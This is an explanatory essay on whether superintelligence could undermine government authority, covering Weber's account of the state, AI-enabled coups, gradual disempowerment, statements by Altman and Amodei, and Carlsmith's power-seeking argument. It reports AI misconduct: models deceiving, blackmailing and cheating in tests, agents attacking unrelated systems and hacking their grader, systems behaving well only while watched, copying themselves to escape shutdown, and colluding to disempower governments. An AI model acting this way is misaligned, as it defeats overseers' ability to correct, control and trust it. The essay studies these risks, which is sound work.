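# Could superintelligence threaten government control? The claims of AI developers and their critics

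## What does it mean to say that superintelligence could threaten government control?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet. Some companies trying to build it say that it could escape human control or give whoever commands it more power than a government has. Critics reply that intelligence is not the same as power, that the warnings benefit the companies that issue them, or that a state can still shut any company down. People on both sides often confuse the question of whether people can control AI systems with the question of whether governments can control what happens in their territory.

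### The basic terms

Breadth of ability matters in defining superintelligence. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without weakening any government. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) defines it more loosely, as AI dramatically more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Neither definition includes a test, so people could still disagree about whether a particular system qualifies long after it exists.

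In the United States, the word now has a second, official meaning. President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order borrows the definition of AI already in US law. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so it would include a film recommender. Developers and their critics are arguing about something much narrower.

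A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. (A model is the trained program behind a product like ChatGPT.)

Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intend. It need not involve malice, or even a goal that sounds bad. In *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, Connolly, Althaus and Skipper take an example from two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep advanced AI safe. A very capable machine told to minimise suffering might painlessly kill everyone, since without humans there is no human suffering. It would have followed its instructions without doing what the people who wrote them wanted. The difficulty doesn't depend on that exact story, because people leave most of what they want unsaid and rely on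 whoever carries out the instruction to fill in the rest.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "intelligence recursion" and treat it as one way people could lose control of AI. For governments, the main concern is speed. A legislature takes months or years to pass a law, and if the loop ran fast, the systems in use when the law took effect might have little in common with those its drafters had in mind. The first developer to enter the loop might also get further ahead of its rivals, and of any regulator trying to understand its products.

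### What a government needs in order to govern

The classic answer comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, whose *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) defines a state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Other people may use force only as far as the state allows. A security guard, for example, can eject a shoplifter because the law permits it. The word "successfully" matters because anyone can make the claim. "Legitimate" matters too, because a state would not have enough police to force every citizen into every act of compliance. Weber thought that people mostly obey because they accept the ruler's right to command, whether out of tradition, devotion to a leader or belief in the law.

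Rulers also need an organisation, which according to Weber requires a staff that obeys and the material goods used in administration and violence. Officials and soldiers obey partly because they think the ruler legitimate, and partly for pay and social honour. Weber thought the fear of losing that pay and honour ultimately bound them to the ruler. He also described how monarchs built the modern state by taking the means of administration, war and finance away from the nobles and others who had owned them. A modern colonel does not own the regiment's guns, and a tax inspector does not own the files. A government that rents its most capable AI systems from a private company has let some of the means of administration pass back into private hands.

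A government also needs information. Officials cannot tax people without knowing what they earn, and an army is of little use to a general who does not know where the enemy is. State authority, then, is a government's ability to make and enforce binding rules in its territory, and it depends on force, revenue, information and the obedience of officials. Each of these supports the others. For example, a government needs revenue to pay its soldiers, and it needs inspectors to collect that revenue.

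Chesterman (2026) points out in *From Slaves to Synths?* that licences, liability and sanctions, the ordinary tools for governing companies, also presume that the state can compel obedience. A fine works because courts, backed by armed force, can seize the money. Chesterman asks whether the human legal order would stay sovereign at all alongside entities that could plan and act far faster than humans can.

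Unlike the other supports, obedience depends on large numbers of people, who can refuse. Weber held that the honour of a civil servant lies in carrying out an order conscientiously even when it seems wrong, and that without such discipline the whole apparatus would fall to pieces. This dependence on obedience is also a check on rulers. A president whose soldiers will not fire on a crowd has no monopoly on force, at least while they refuse. Machines that could do the work of soldiers and clerks would free rulers from this dependence and so remove the check.

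State authority also comes in degrees. A government can lose a mountain province to rebels, or much of its customs revenue to smugglers, and still govern the rest of the country. "Threatening government control" can therefore mean anything from a company getting away with ignoring a law to the end of the state, and a company's ability to ignore a law is not evidence that it could bring down the government.

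### Control over AI and control over a country

In this debate, human control means people's ability to direct, correct or shut down an AI system, and loss of control means they can no longer do so. Neither term refers to governments, and human control of AI could fail without government control failing, or the reverse.

People can lose control of an AI system while the state keeps its authority, at least for as long as the system lacks the means or the inclination to attack the state. Suppose that an AI system copies itself onto rented computers in several countries, and its developer cannot find all the copies to switch them off. Taxes still come in, courts still sit and the police still follow orders. The government may well be using its authority to hunt for the computers.

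Suppose that a general has an AI system that does exactly what it is told. The general tells it to cut the communications of every army unit loyal to the government, take over the ministries' computers and direct a fleet of armed drones around the capital. By morning, the elected government has lost its authority, although the AI has remained under complete human control.

The same split appears between countries. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that loses control of its AI in a hurried race endangers every other state, and that a state that builds a highly capable AI and keeps control of it directly threatens its rivals' survival.

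The distinction affects which remedies would work. Chesterman divides the risks of superintelligence into a control problem (whether people could contain or deactivate the system) and an alignment problem (whether its goals would stay consistent with human values). Solving both in the narrowest sense, so that an AI system reliably did whatever its operator wanted, would deal with the runaway copies but not the general, and might make the coup easier. The familiar reply that people can always pull the plug also fails in the general's case, because the person who could shut the system down is the one giving it orders.

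### Three forms of the claim

When people say that superintelligence could threaten governments, they may be making any of three claims.

In the best-known version of this threat, AI systems themselves override governments. This would require systems whose goals differ from those their makers intended and which are capable enough to resist correction and defeat whatever the state uses against them. Chesterman describes how a superintelligence could predict and neutralise attempts to limit it, or manipulate people into compliance. In this scenario, people first lose control of the AI, and governments then lose their authority to it.

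A different claim is that people who command AI could overpower governments. Here the AI does what its commanders want, and the danger comes from them. They might be a company's executives, a group of officers or a head of government. People who seized power in the past needed thousands of supporters to hold the streets and run government offices. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that uses AI in place of those supporters. If a sitting president carried one out, the state in Weber's sense would survive with a stronger monopoly on force, but the lawful government and the limits on it would fall. This version of the claim covers two different outcomes, that the state is defeated and that the public loses its say over the state.

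Governments might also lose control gradually, without anyone seizing it. In what is called gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Tax revenue from wages could shrink as AI does more of the work, and officials could come to depend on advice they cannot check. Chesterman notes that misaligned AI can erode democratic norms without causing a catastrophe, through small biases towards efficiency over dignity or surveillance over autonomy. Every step might be legal and popular, and it would be hard to identify when the government lost control.

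A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the others, because they rest on different facts. A laboratory test in which a model resists being switched off is evidence about AI systems overriding people, but has almost no bearing on tax revenue. The claims also require different levels of AI capability. AI systems would probably have to be superintelligent, or close to it, to defeat a government against the wishes of everyone running those systems. A coup with AI help, or a gradual loss of human control over decisions, could begin with much less capable systems.

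### Where the idea comes from

The idea that machines could take control is older than the AI companies that now express it. Turing (1951) raised it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He argued that if machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He referred listeners to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which a country has destroyed its machines for fear that they would come to dominate people. Turing's famous remark is very short and does not explain how machines would take control, so it could as easily refer to gradual displacement as to a takeover. His more immediate subject was the intellectuals who might resist such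 machines for fear of losing their jobs.

In a 1965 article quoted by Connolly and colleagues, I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people could, and there would "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. This mechanism is the original form of recursive self-improvement. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

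"Unquestionably" is too strong. Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement could be small, and the next one could take a long time. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, progress slows down and there is no intelligence explosion. Good's argument shows that a loop of self-improvement is possible, but we would need evidence to know how fast it would run.

In an earlier discussion of very capable machines, Good (1962) wrote that there should sooner or later be only one, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Good was therefore linking very capable AI to the authority of governments three years before the term "intelligence explosion" appeared.

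The philosopher Nick Bostrom has shaped the modern vocabulary more than anyone else. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) observes that people are cleverer than gorillas, though not stronger, and that gorillas' fate now depends more on people than on gorillas themselves. It suggests that humanity's fate might come to depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way. The comparison conveys the worry well but proves little, since gorillas did not design humans and had no chance to set conditions beforehand.

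Bostrom also offered a more exact concept, the decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a lead large enough to overpower all rivals, including governments, and completely dominate the world. The holder could be an AI system acting for itself or a company or state that commands one, so the concept appears in arguments about both runaway machines and coups. But a threat to government doesn't require that large a lead. The general with the drones has to defeat only one government. And an AI system could wreck a state without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage, if it destroyed itself in the process.

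## What have the leading developers said?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, have both warned that AI could escape human control and that it could give a few people far too much power. They mostly write about "people" or "humanity" losing control and rarely describe a government falling, so readers have to infer what would happen to states. Amodei writes more explicitly about governments, both as possible victims and as possible culprits.

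### AI that people cannot control

Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever gave an early version of the warning in a post for OpenAI on 22 May 2023. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They compared superintelligence with nuclear energy and synthetic biology, and wrote of "existential risk", which usually means a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which people never recover. They did not explain how the harm would come about, but they described making a superintelligence safe as an unsolved research problem, so their warning comes closest to the claim that AI systems could override governments. They mentioned governments only as possible regulators of the technology.

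Amodei gave a much fuller account in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026. He asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people appears in about 2027, all of them more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman and able to act ten times as fast as other countries. The country represents what he calls powerful AI, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, by military means or through influence. It would have no bodies, but it could take over self-driving cars and robots, or pay people to act for it.

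Most of the argument then concerns the condition "if it chose to". Amodei rejects two opposite answers. One is that AI models will do what people train them to do and, like a robot vacuum cleaner, have no source for an impulse to rebel. He understands this to be the view of Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years. Amodei replies that developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat in tests, and that training a model is more like growing something than building it.

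The other answer is that training will inevitably make capable models seek power, because power helps with almost any task. Amodei thinks people who say this have mistaken a vague argument for a proof. He says they assume a model pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text.

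Amodei's own position is more modest than either. He argues that training produces strange behaviour for many reasons, that some of this behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that it will matter more as models become more capable. For example, a model might learn to rebel from science fiction, or take a moral idea to the extreme of killing people. He calls misalignment a real risk but denies that anyone can show from first principles that it is inevitable, or even probable.

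In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the development of more capable models. One was an incident involving a group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). The incident is named after OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. Amodei says the agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

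Amodei's other reason is the speed of AI progress. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it does more and more of the work of building its successors. He fears that this recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems.

The botnet forecast is an extrapolation from one incident, and Amodei presents it as a worry rather than an estimate. Even if it came true, it would not amount to AI overriding governments. A state whose tax office and army could not trust their computers would be in serious trouble, but it would still have police, soldiers and officials, and could presumably use them to regain control of the computers.

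Altman gave a similar but shorter warning that month. In a post on X, which Scribner (2026) covered in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, he wrote that AI progress could go very badly in two ways. The first is that humans lose control of AI, which he called "unacceptable". He wanted safety techniques to stay ahead of what models can do.

Both men then urged world leaders to work together because the technology could outpace humanity's ability to control it, Compton and Lachter (2026) report in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*. In September, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most capable AI, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also argued that AI companies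 cannot deal with the risks alone, Outlook Business reports. These appeals all depend on governments still having the authority to act.

### Companies and governments that command AI

The second danger in Altman's September post was that AI could concentrate enormous power in one person, company or country. He wrote that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one of them used an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose a worldview on everyone else. He described a "narrow middle path" on which neither AI nor a small group of people gains too much control.

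Five months earlier, on 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that future power could belong either to "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" or, in a decentralised way, to people. He preferred the second and said that AI companies, such as his own, should not make the key decisions about AI by themselves. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that governments and individuals should not hold concentrated power either. They argued from history that such power makes societies fragile, while widely shared power makes them more adaptable and free.

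These are weak versions of the claim that people who command AI could overpower governments. A handful of companies could hold most of the real power while presidents and parliaments stayed in office but decided less and less. Altman does not say that a company would defeat a state.

Altman described a more violent idea to OpenAI's staff in October 2026, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. It was one of three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, and in it a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. Describing the idea does not mean he endorsed it, and around the end of that month he argued against having a single superintelligence in a podcast interview, as Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter *AI*. Still, the proposal shows how a safety plan could threaten state authority. If a company used force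 to destroy its rivals' chips without a government's permission, a state that allowed it would, in Weber's terms, lose its monopoly on legitimate force.

Amodei worries most about governments, then about companies. He argues that AI would free autocrats from depending on people who may refuse a cruel order. He describes swarms of armed drones that could follow every citizen, surveillance that could detect disloyalty before it spread, propaganda based on years of knowledge about each person, and strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck". If only one country had these tools, it could also dominate the others, and he fears the result could be a worldwide dictatorship.

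He ranks the possible culprits by how much they worry him:

1. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already has an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies with advanced AI come next. They have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around them.
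3. Undemocratic countries with large datacentres could seize those datacentres and use the AI running in them, although they could not develop better models that way.
4. AI companies are last, which Amodei finds "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one.

Companies control the datacentres, the best models and the expertise, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash. But they lack, in his words, "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state", so much of what a company would have to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal or at least look very suspicious. Without a recognised right to command, even a company with brilliant AI would still have to get soldiers and officials to obey it, or replace them with machines.

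The order of the list is debatable. Amodei says he is worried about those with the most access to AI, those who start with the most political power and those with a history of repression. Governments meet the last two criteria almost by definition. Ranked by access alone, the companies would be near the top, because they build the models and everyone else has to buy, copy or confiscate them.

He has also said his own position makes him uneasy. In February 2026 he told an Indian podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the power building up in AI companies, Fortune (2026) reported. He thought this buildup had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that there was some randomness in who ended up leading such companies.

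In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warned of a "surprise seizure of power". AI might suddenly give someone enormous power while bypassing the usual democratic checks, perhaps in secret. For instance, an automated drone army could carry out unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse. He also pointed out that companies have captured states before, or come to act like states, citing the East India Company. He concluded that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

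The East India Company is a good precedent for a company overpowering foreign rulers, but not for one escaping its own government. It governed much of India with a private army, but under a charter from the British state, and in 1858 the British government took over its territories.

### Losing control without a seizure of power

Amodei also makes the third form of the claim in his January essay. He thinks democracy ultimately depends on the fact that an economy cannot run without the population. If AI does most of the work, ordinary people lose that leverage, and a few very rich people could steer the government without breaking any law. He worries that this has already started.

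Amodei compares today's fortunes with that of John D. Rockefeller, the richest American industrialist of the late nineteenth century, whose wealth came to about 2% of the US economy. The same share in January 2026 would have been about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion. Amodei can imagine AI companies, chipmakers and related firms together taking in about $3 trillion a year, with personal fortunes well into the trillions. He adds that AI datacentres already account for a substantial part of US growth, which ties the government's interests to those of the companies. He thinks this helps explain why technology companies are reluctant to criticise the government and why the government opposes regulating AI.

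In this scenario, the public would lose its influence over the state, though the state itself might be richer and better armed than before. Amodei's evidence is also weaker here. Rockefeller's fortune did not end American democracy, and the share of an economy that one person owns is only a rough guide to that person's power over officials.

Altman and Pachocki came close to the same claim in June, when they wrote that entirely automating everything "would be dangerous" and unfulfilling. They argued that people should keep setting the direction, and that "deciding what is worth doing" would be a key long-term role for them. Yet they also listed an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's three main goals, and expected that AI might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They said that this researcher must stay steerable and accountable, and that they need its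 help to make AI safe. These aims are compatible in principle, but the more of the research the AI does, the less of it OpenAI's staff will know first-hand when they decide what is worth doing.

### Would people give up authority or lose the ability to use it?

Altman and Amodei differ most in how they think people would lose authority. Altman often describes it as something people might give away. In early November 2026 he warned against surrendering decision-making power to advanced AI, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*. On 30 November he and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they would give up on superintelligence if building it meant losing "humanity's control over its own future", and that they wanted every other frontier developer to promise the same.

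OpenAI believes AI should give people as much power over their own lives as possible. It sees this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. Smarter AI helps people find treatments for diseases, start businesses and defend against cyberattacks, but past some point it could leave them with no real say over the future. On this view, people can still decide how far AI should go, though they could decide badly.

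Amodei more often describes scenarios in which people's consent is no longer needed. In one, the country of geniuses takes over whether or not anyone agrees. In another, a drone army obeys its commander, and citizens without powerful AI of their own cannot overthrow the government that owns it. In a third, workers the economy doesn't need can still vote and strike, but with much less effect.

Both men hold both views, but with different emphasis. Altman put losing control of AI first among his two dangers, and Amodei worries that people could end up as "puppets" of AI systems that watch them constantly and tell them what to do, in lives that are good but not free. The difference in emphasis matters for governments. A government can protect itself against officials handing their decisions to machines by refusing to let them, and an ordinary law may be enough. But if the danger is that officials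 will become unable to enforce any decision, governments have to act before that happens, because they could not enforce a law passed afterwards.

The two dangers can also combine when a government gives up authority by choice and then loses the ability to recover it. Suppose a tax ministry lets an AI system assess every return because it is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. The minister can take the work back at any time. Ten years later, the human assessors have retired, the rules have grown too complicated for anyone to apply by hand, and taking the work back would mean collecting no tax for a year.

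Competition also makes the choice less free, because a careful company can lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI's leaders think that competition between companies helps to prevent a concentration of power, but they also want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, as Constantin reports. They say that when OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, it did so "at a real competitive cost".

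Altman and Amodei also disagree about what would keep power spread out. Altman wants to put very capable AI in the hands of as many people as possible. Amodei doubts that many AI systems would reliably keep one another in check, because companies train them in similar ways and so they may fail in similar ways. The systems may even all derive from a handful of underlying models. If he is right, a billion people with their own AI systems would be less independent of one another than they seemed. In April, however, Altman wrote that OpenAI might at times have to give up some of this empowerment for more resilience.

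### The heads of other companies

In May 2023, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, joined Altman and Amodei in signing a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The statement did not mention governments losing power or how extinction might happen.

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked companies to pause training their largest models for six months. In September 2026, Scribner listed him with Altman and Amodei among the chief executives calling for a slowdown because of how AI could affect humanity.

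Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI has put more weight on what companies choose to build. When Microsoft announced a superintelligence team in late 2025, he said the team would pursue "humanist superintelligence", advanced AI that works in the service of people, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. He promised to develop safety guardrails alongside new capabilities. Amodei is unsure whether a company can achieve this aim.

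Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sounded less worried in a public letter of July 2025. He wanted to give everyone a personal superintelligence to help them pursue their own goals, and said rivals wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. He acknowledged new safety concerns in a couple of sentences. Like Altman, he treated concentrated power as a danger and wide access as the answer, but he gave much less attention to the possibility that people could lose control of the systems themselves.

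### How positions have changed since 2023

The views of OpenAI's leaders have shifted over time. In 2023 they argued that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop anyone from creating superintelligence. They said the benefits were so large, the costs were falling so fast and so many groups were joining in that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. However, they suggested that companies could agree to limit how fast AI improved each year.

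The company's tone was calmer for a while after that. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a forum in Seoul in August 2024 that as models become more capable, "they become in a lot of ways more controllable too", Bernama (2024) reported. The following year Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff towards superintelligence had begun, but that in the most important ways the 2030s might not be wildly different, and people would still love their families and swim in lakes. But he also wrote that a small misalignment could do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use the same system.

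By November 2026 Altman was saying that OpenAI would rather not build superintelligence at all than lose control of the future to it. Nobody can test that promise until someone decides that building superintelligence would mean losing control. Even so, it goes further than the 2023 post, which called for strong public oversight but concluded that, because stopping was so hard, "we have to get it right".

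Amodei's position changed more sharply, over eight months. In January 2026 he called stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and if every democracy held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He thought a slight slowdown was the most that was possible, and that democracies could risk it if they denied China advanced chips. In September he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, but insisted that he did not mean a halt.

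Amodei says he did not want a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares learning about alignment from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

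That explains what people would do with the time, but it doesn't answer Amodei's own objection from January that rivals would not stop. Faster progress and the incident with OpenAI's agents make slowing down more attractive, but they don't obviously make it easier to persuade China to do the same. Amodei puts coordination with authoritarian governments last in his plan, and asks for it only "to the extent this is possible".

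## How could AI systems themselves override a government?

Amodei's country of geniuses could take over the world only "if it chose to". The argument that AI systems might choose to do so, and might succeed, has four steps. First, training can produce goals that nobody intended. Second, resources and continued operation are useful for most goals. Third, a capable enough system could pursue both while people tried to stop it. Fourth, governments would by then rely on such systems for defence and administration, so they would have to fight back with tools they could not trust.

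A system's "goal" here means the outcome it reliably steers towards. The system need not feel anything to have one. A chess program, for example, steers towards checkmate without wanting anything.

Carlsmith (2021) examined most of these steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, and assigned probabilities to his version of the argument. He is more doubtful about several of the steps than readers might expect from his subject.

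### Goals that nobody intended

Developers adjust a model until its behaviour scores well on some measure. They do not write a goal into it, and they neither directly control nor fully understand what the resulting system pursues.

Sometimes the instruction itself is flawed, as with the machine told to minimise suffering. Walsh (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, compares such cases to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found he couldn't eat.

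A system can also learn the wrong goal from a reasonable measure. Suppose a tax authority trains a system to find evaded tax and rewards it whenever a human inspector confirms a case. A system that aims to catch fraud will behave just like one that aims to get the inspector's approval, until fooling an inspector becomes easier than finding fraud.

Developers know about this problem and test for it. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many failures before release, and he thinks that training strongly against any observable grab for power might greatly reduce the problem. But a system might behave well only when it is observed. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), the danger requires that some systems know whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith is unsure how common such deception would be, since the system would need goals that reach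 beyond the test and would have to fool people who were looking for deception. But those people have little evidence besides the system's behaviour. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that developers admit they can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it.

### Why most goals make power useful

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and resist changes to their goals. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It is usually called instrumental convergence, because different final goals converge on the same means.

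One AI system might run a country's railways and another might search for new drugs. Neither has to value its own survival, but neither can do its job if someone switches it off, and more computers would help with both jobs. If the transport minister wants to retrain the railway system to run buses, fewer trains will run, so the minister is an obstacle to the system's current goal. Carlsmith stresses that such a system need not feel anything like hatred of people. He contrasts it with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

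A system will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help most people get what they want, yet few rob banks, because they care about other things and might go to prison. A program that translates a letter in ten seconds gains nothing from seizing a datacentre. Carlsmith therefore limits his argument to systems he calls APS, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. They make plans and carry them out, and they model the world well enough to represent what they could gain from power over people. He acknowledges that the world might not need such systems, because collections of specialised tools could do much of the same work.

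Proponents of the argument reply that customers want AI that can carry out a long project by itself, and that planning and strategic awareness probably help with that. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to build the kind of system the argument applies to. The risk of being caught would not deter such a system permanently either. Carlsmith points out that a strategically capable system would rarely try to seize power when it was likely to fail. It might behave well for years after its release and stop when its chances improved, so a government could infer little about its later behaviour from how it behaved while it was weak.

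### From seeking power to keeping it

A system that seeks power may not get it. Carlsmith describes many methods a system could try, including breaking into computers, stealing or earning money, renting hardware to run more copies of itself, and paying, deceiving or blackmailing people into acting for it. To break into computers, it would have to get past the defences in place at the time, which other AI systems may have strengthened. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide. Greater intelligence also does not guarantee control. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice, and a system that outperforms any individual may still lose to a large organisation with good technology and AI of its own.

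People would also learn from early failures. If an AI system stole money or seized part of a power grid, governments could contain it, recall the product, pass laws and negotiate treaties. Carlsmith sees encouraging precedents in nuclear power, which countries such as the United States greatly reduced partly because of accidents, and in human cloning, which people have held back from mainly for ethical reasons.

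But fast recursive self-improvement might not leave time for this kind of correction, and safer methods may cost more than competing developers are willing to pay. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many backup copies that people could not remove them all without shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. A government might refuse to do either and share power with the system instead. The government would still collect taxes and run schools, but it would have accepted a rival on its territory that it could not command and that had reason to keep expanding.

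### Governments that cannot do without AI

States are unlikely to avoid such systems. Hendrycks and colleagues consider AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in military command increasingly essential to national strength. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares governments to police who need cars to catch criminals in cars. She argues that governments will need AI to fix software flaws that AI finds, detect fraud that AI commits and defend against intelligent drones. Eventually, in her view, every military would depend wholly on AI for protection from all the other AI-run militaries.

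At that point machines would make up most of the army, so a takeover would not look like an attack on it from outside. A president who ordered the armed forces to shut down their AI systems might have to send the order through those systems.

Cotra fears that the systems running the American and Chinese militaries could then cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their misaligned goals differed. This happens in one ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by a group of researchers, published in April 2025. The rival systems negotiate what both governments believe is a peace deal, and build a joint successor that serves the systems' own goals.

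Rival systems have reasons to make such a bargain. A war could destroy them both, and if they stayed obedient, people could retrain them at any time. Half the world might serve each system's goal better than war or retraining. But no court would enforce the deal, and one system could gain by exposing the other. A government could even offer a reward for doing so, although it would need a way to check the information. The scenario undermines the idea that competition between states will automatically keep their AI systems in check, but it gives much less reason to think that the systems would trust one another.

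A government can also choose how far to depend on AI. It could let AI assess tax returns while keeping missiles under separate human command, and train officers to fight without AI. But people may be too slow for combat. If a rival's drones react in milliseconds, a general who insists on approving every shot will lose the battle, and the general's government will press for more automation. This pressure is weaker in a tax office, where a month's delay does little harm, so a state might keep control of its administration longer than of its weapons.

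### Why the law would offer little protection

Licences, liability and sanctions depend on the state's ability to compel obedience, but the state has few ways to compel an AI system. It cannot imprison one, and unless the system has bank accounts, it cannot freeze them.

The law currently holds people, rather than machines, responsible for what machines do. Chesterman explains that when an algorithm makes a mistake, the law treats it as the user's mistake, just as a slip of the pen binds the writer. But traditional liability rules assume a chain of human causes, which is harder to establish when a system does things that neither its maker nor its user could predict.

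Some scholars would therefore make AI systems legal persons, as companies are. A state could already do this, because it decides what counts as a legal person. Chesterman objects that damages would be "an empty formality" if the new person owned nothing, and that manufacturers could use it to avoid liability. Other writers have proposed trying robots as criminals and punishing them with reprogramming or destruction. However, a court could carry out such a sentence only if it already controlled the system, and people worry about systems it can't control.

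The law still applies to the people and companies around an AI system. Courts can order a datacentre to cut the power or a bank to freeze money that a person is holding for the system. A developer who faces ruinous liability has a strong reason to test carefully before release. These are good reasons to have such laws, but they work mainly while someone within a court's jurisdiction can still switch the system off. After that, a judge may order a company to shut down its model, and the company may be eager to comply, but copies could be running on foreign computers that neither of them can find.

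### How likely is it?

Carlsmith estimated the probability that all this would end in an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. He divided the argument into six premises and judged how likely each was if all the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true.

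| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---:|---:|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of those in use seek power in ways that together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
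| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The probabilities Carlsmith assigned to his premises multiply to 5.14%, which he rounded to 5%. He added that he would probably raise the estimate by one or two percentage points to account for disasters that do not fit the premises.

The final figure is the probability of a more extreme outcome than AI overriding a government, since a state could fall without nearly all of humanity permanently losing power. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 13.5% chance of reaching the fourth premise, which involves a trillion dollars of damage, and a large state might lose its authority somewhere between that premise and the fifth. But that much damage would not necessarily bring down a government. The US government survived Covid-19, which cost the country about $16 trillion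 by an estimate that Carlsmith cites.

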